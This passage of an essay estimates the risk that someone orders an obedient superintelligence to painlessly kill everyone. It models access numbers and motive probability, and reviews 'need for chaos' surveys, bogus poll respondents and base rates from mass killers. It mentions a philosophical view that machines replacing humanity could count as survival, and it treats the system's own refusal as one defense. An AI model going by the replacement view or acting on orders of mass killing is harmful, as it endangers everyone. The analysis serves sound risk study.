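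Painlessness makes the largest difference to someone who accepts an equivalence view and also agrees with the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus, who argued that death can't harm us because once we are dead there is nobody left to harm. If so, an instant death that nobody saw coming would harm no one. Most people reject this argument. They think a woman murdered in her sleep at thirty has lost something, even though she felt nothing. On their view, painlessly killing eight billion people would cause eight billion such losses.

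Painlessness would still make the killing less bad. People who knew humanity was about to end would feel a despair that ordinary disasters don't cause, because they couldn't console themselves that their children or anyone else would survive. A sudden, unforeseen death would spare them this.

On a further-loss view, painlessness hardly matters, because the lost future can far outweigh the pain of dying. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that even a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. But replacing humans with AI could remove most of this objection. Some philosophers use "humanity" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even machines. Someone who counted happy machines as our descendants could say that humanity had survived even if every living human had been painlessly killed.

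## How motive, access and numbers combine: a worked estimate

Even if hardly anybody would order a superintelligence to kill everyone, somebody might. Terrorists, genocidal groups and self-proclaimed executioners may each be unlikely to kill painlessly, but the chance that anyone does also depends on how many people could.

Suppose that *N* people have access, and that each has the same probability *p* of acting within some period, such as a decade. The chance that one particular person doesn't act is 1 − *p*. If they all decide independently, the chance that nobody acts is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one person acts is therefore:

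1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *N* × *p* is much smaller than 1, the risk is almost exactly *N* × *p*, so doubling the number of people doubles it. Once *N* × *p* is well above 1, the risk is close to 100% and adding people hardly changes it.

Torres applied this reasoning to accidents, imagining a world of ten billion people in which 500 have access to a "doomsday button" and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that nobody presses it in a decade is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance of disaster is about 99.3 percent. Even with only 69 such people, disaster would be more likely than not. To reduce the risk from 500 people to 1 percent, each person's chance of pressing the button would have to be only about 1 in 50,000 per decade.

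The arithmetic is the same for deliberate acts, but *p* should be far below 1 percent, because people who want everyone dead are much rarer than careless people.

### Twenty controllers or a hundred million users

The numbers in these two cases are invented. In the first, 20 people control the only superintelligence, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of ordering it to kill everyone within a decade. The chance that at least one of them gives the order is about 0.02 percent. In the second, anyone can download the system, and 100 million people use it. Each user has a one in 10 million chance of giving the order, a hundredth of a controller's chance. On average, ten users would give it, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.99 percent.

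Both cases assume that anyone who gives the order succeeds. If police, rival systems or the machine's own refusal stopped 99 percent of attempts, each person's chance of success would be *p* × 0.01, and the risk from the users would fall to 9.5 percent. Reducing it to about 1 percent would require stopping 99.9 percent of attempts.

These figures include killers who don't care how their victims die. If only one in a hundred insisted on painlessness, the chance of a successful painless attempt by a user would be about 0.1 percent, assuming the defenses worked equally well against everyone. That number is small mainly because it excludes the other 99 killers, and the total risk is still 9.5 percent. The share who insist on painlessness could also rise above one in a hundred, because a painless option might attract people who would otherwise never try.

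Requiring three of the 20 controllers to agree would lower the risk, but how much depends on whether they decide independently. If they do, the chance that all three members of a given group want the killing is 0.00001 cubed, and with 1,140 possible groups of three, the total risk is about one in a trillion. But colleagues talk to one another, and they can lie. If a controller who wanted the killing had a 10 percent chance of persuading or deceiving each of the two others he needed, the risk would be one in 500,000. That is more than a million times the first figure, though still a hundred times lower than with no rule.

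The table starts from the 20 controllers, with nothing to stop them, and changes one input at a time.

| Change to the case of 20 controllers | Risk per decade |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02% |
| 100 million people have access instead of 20 | Practically 100% |
| Each person's chance of acting is one in 10 million | 0.0002% |
| Defenses stop 99% of attempts | 0.0002% |
| Only the 1% who insist on painlessness count | 0.0002% |
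| Three must agree, and decide independently | About one in a trillion |
| Three must agree, and may persuade or deceive one another | 0.0002% |

Apart from the doubtful one-in-a-trillion figure, the number of people with access, *N*, affects the result most, because its two values differ by a factor of five million, while the two values of *p* differ by a factor of only a hundred. For small risks, doubling *N* has the same effect as doubling *p*. A company could also change *N* within a day by publishing a model's weights, much faster than anyone could change human character.

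Small restrictions on access barely lower the risk once many people have it. Halving the number of users to 50 million would lower the risk only to 99.3 percent. Cutting the number to a million would lower the risk to 9.5 percent, as would stopping 99 percent of attempts by the original 100 million users.

With 100 million users and no defenses, the risk would stay below 1 percent only if *p* were below about one in ten billion, which is less than one such person in the world.

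### What surveys say about destructive wishes

No ordinary survey could measure a probability that small. Even if *p* were one in 10 million and everyone answered honestly, researchers would need to question about 30 million people to have a 95 percent chance of finding one who would act.

The closest well-studied subject is the "need for chaos". *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) defines it as wanting to tear down the existing order so that something new can begin. The data come from eight surveys of Americans from 2018 to 2022, with 10,921 participants in all. Participants rated statements on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. One statement is that society should be burned to the ground. The most relevant statement here is that the participant fantasizes about a natural disaster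 wiping out most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

Most people scored low. In the first survey, of 1,004 adults, the average was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an earlier version of the paper became known for more alarming figures. The New York Times' *The Trump Voters Whose ‘Need for Chaos’ Obliterates Everything Else* (2019) reported that 24 percent agreed that society should be burned to the ground, and 40 percent agreed with the thought "just let them all burn" about political and social institutions. According to *Chaos Theory* (Darrach, 2020), the 40 percent "did not disagree", which could include everyone who chose the neutral answer.

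That difference can more than double a result. In Verasight's *About seven in ten reject the idea*, a poll of 1,000 Americans in early 2025, 14 percent agreed that society should be burned to the ground, but only 4 percent agreed strongly. Another 18 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. MPR News (2024) reported a poll in which 22 percent of men and 19 percent of women agreed with the statement about letting institutions burn, but only 7 percent of men and 3 percent of women agreed strongly.

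Published polls have put the statement about humanity to far fewer people. *A need for chaos powers some Americans' support for Elon Musk*, by Young and Arceneaux, reports a 2025 survey of 1,600 Americans in which fewer than 20 percent agreed with each of four statements, including this one. *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, by Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, uses surveys of 12,250 people in four countries and sorts them statistically into groups with similar answers. Members of the "High Chaos" group averaged about 6 out of 7 on the statement about humanity. They made up 3 percent of the British sample, 5 percent of the American, 8 percent of the Australian and 10 percent of the Canadian.

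A further 8 to 13 percent were "Rebuilders", who wanted to tear institutions down and replace them with something better. On average they slightly disagreed with the statement about humanity (3.5), which suggests that many people who say they want to burn everything down mean the government.

*Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) reports an average of 1.6 out of 7 for the same statement among 817 German speakers. The most common answer was the lowest possible. The researchers had removed a few people who failed an attention check or admitted that they hadn't answered seriously. The volunteers weren't representative of any country, so the low average doesn't prove that Germans in general agree with the statement less than Canadians do.

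### Why the answers overstate intent

Taken literally, the American figure for "High Chaos" would mean that some 13 million adults enjoy imagining the death of most of humanity, but not that they want omnicide, let alone that they are willing to carry it out. In the fantasy the statement describes, nature does the killing and some people survive. The statement doesn't mention whether the victims suffer. The early paper, whose surveys recorded what people think when they sit alone at a computer, warned that it could not claim that many Americans were ready even to fight the police, The New York Times reported.

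In an opt-in poll, people volunteer, often for a small reward, and some rush through without thinking about the questions or trying to answer truthfully. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested this in a survey of 11,114 American adults. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, which would be about 1,100 people, far more than have ever been there. Eight percent said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 6 percent said they used a social media platform that Mercer's team had invented. In all, 18 percent answered yes to at least one of four such questions.

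Bogus answers matter more because they aren't evenly spread. An earlier study by the Pew Research Center, where Mercer works, found that bogus respondents made up 4 to 7 percent of its opt-in samples, tended to choose positive answers and often claimed to be young. In another Pew opt-in poll, 12 percent of adults under 30 said they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share rounds to zero.

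When a wish is very rare, false reports of it can far outnumber true ones. Suppose one person in a million truly wants to kill everyone, and researchers question a million people. If 5 percent of the answers are bogus and half of those are yes, the survey will contain 25,000 false yeses and one true one, assuming the person with the wish answers honestly.

The "High Chaos" group shows possible signs of the same habit. In the American sample, its members were more likely than people with low scores to agree that the death penalty is never justified, which is surprising if they enjoy mass death. They were also more likely to say they would work for a political party, join a lawful protest and join an illegal one. Perhaps they are angry people who hate the state's power to kill and like politics, but some may simply have been agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Arceneaux and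 colleagues noticed a related problem in a different group, whose members gave middling answers to everything and, in the United States and Britain, tended to admit that they don't take surveys seriously.

Bogus answers don't explain everything. Petersen and colleagues added two statements in favor of order, so that somebody who agreed with everything no longer got the highest score, and the distribution of scores hardly changed. In the German study, people with a higher need for chaos were also considerably more likely to think political violence could be justified (a correlation of about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match). The scale seems to measure real hostility to society, which is much more common than a wish to end it.

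Other surveys that mention the end of humanity don't ask whether people would cause it. Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, describes research on how much worse people think it would be if a catastrophe killed everyone instead of 99 percent. IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end* reports that 28.9 percent of 3,400 people expected the end within their lifetime, but people can expect a disaster without wanting it. A poll that asked "Would you kill everyone if you could do it painlessly?" would be more relevant, but it would attract the same jokes and careless answers, and people who would do it might say no.

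### Estimating from behavior

Actions are harder to fake than survey answers. One of the Columbine attackers and the Palm Springs bomber wanted everyone dead, and both died in their attacks. Two such people in 26 years, out of roughly seven billion, is a rate of about one in ten billion per decade. At that rate, giving 100 million typical people access to an obedient superintelligence would create a risk of about 1 percent per decade.

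This estimate is close to a minimum, because it rests on two cases rather than a worldwide count, and a person who would never build a bomb might still type an order to a superintelligence. But neither man ever had the chance to kill everyone, and either might have hesitated. The bomber said he wanted to end suffering, yet his method injured four strangers.

Health workers who murder patients suggest a much higher rate. Of the 54 convictions that Yorker and colleagues found over 36 years, 45 were for serial murder. If there were 30 million nurses and doctors at any one time, about one in 2.4 million became a convicted serial murderer per decade. At that rate, 100 million people would produce about 40 killers per decade. But killing patients one by one requires a different intention from killing everyone, including one's own family, so this rate is probably far too high for omnicide.

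The two estimates differ by a factor of about 4,000. With 20 controllers, both give a negligible risk, at most about one in 100,000 per decade. With 100 million users, the lower estimate gives a 1 percent risk and the higher one near certainty. Better knowledge of human motives would therefore matter much more if many people had access.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that everybody has the same *p*. This is false, but it makes little difference, because when the probabilities are small, only their total matters. Someone who was as likely as not to give the order would add about as much risk as seven million users with a *p* of one in 10 million. A background check that excluded that person would therefore reduce the risk more than one that excluded a million harmless users.

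Independence is a worse assumption, because people imitate each other. Suppose that in nine decades out of ten nobody wants to kill everyone, and that in the tenth the idea becomes fashionable and *p* rises to one in a million. The average is still one in 10 million, but the risk from 100 million users in a randomly chosen decade is now about 10 percent instead of nearly 100, because the attempts are concentrated in one decade out of ten. This lower risk depends on holding the average fixed, and imitation would probably raise the average by giving the idea to people who would never have had it themselves.

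Doubt about *p* has a similar effect. Someone who thinks *p* is equally likely to be one in 10 million or one in a trillion should put the users' risk at about 50 percent. Averaging the two values before applying the formula would give over 99 percent, which is wrong because there is almost no danger if the lower value is correct. A single confident figure for the risk usually depends on an unstated guess of this kind.

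Experience would correct the guesses only slowly. If 100 million people had access for ten years and nobody tried anything, one could reasonably conclude that *p* was below about three in 100 million. But a *p* just under that limit would still mean a 95 percent risk in the next decade. A successful attempt would leave no one to revise the estimate, so anyone looking back would find no successes on record, whatever the risk had been.

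*p* may also change once the means exist. Bertrams and Krispenz treat the need for chaos as a changeable state of mind rather than a fixed trait. Arceneaux told Darrach about an experiment in which people played catch on a computer and the other players stopped throwing them the ball. Being left out raised their need for chaos slightly. Such a trivial snub is weak evidence about murder. But if a few minutes of exclusion can shift people's answers at all, we can't rely on a survey taken before superintelligence to learn what they would want after losing their jobs or standing to it.

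### Agreeing about motives, disagreeing about the threat

Two people can agree about human nature and still reach opposite conclusions about the risk because they assume different numbers of people with access. Suppose both think a typical person with access has one chance in 10 million per decade of ordering everyone's death. If one of them assumes 20 controllers, she will put the risk at one in 500,000 per decade and may dismiss it. If the other assumes 100 million users, he will think disaster almost certain unless something stops the attempts. They could argue about motives, such as whether terrorists want an audience, without discovering that they disagree about the number of people with access.

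Writers on catastrophic risk also make different assumptions about who has access. *Who shapes global risk* points out that ordinary people have no influence over whether India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war, because very few groups hold that kind of power. Luke Kemp's concept of "Agents of Doom" leads to a similar focus, since it starts with who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened, instead of with people who wish for one. Torres began with individuals who might want to destroy the world, but later argued for combining the two approaches.

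Both pictures could be accurate at different times. A superintelligence might begin under the control of 20 people and become available to millions a few months later. The risk of mass killing would at first depend heavily on the character of those 20 people, but after the wider release it would depend far more on whether the system refused to kill.
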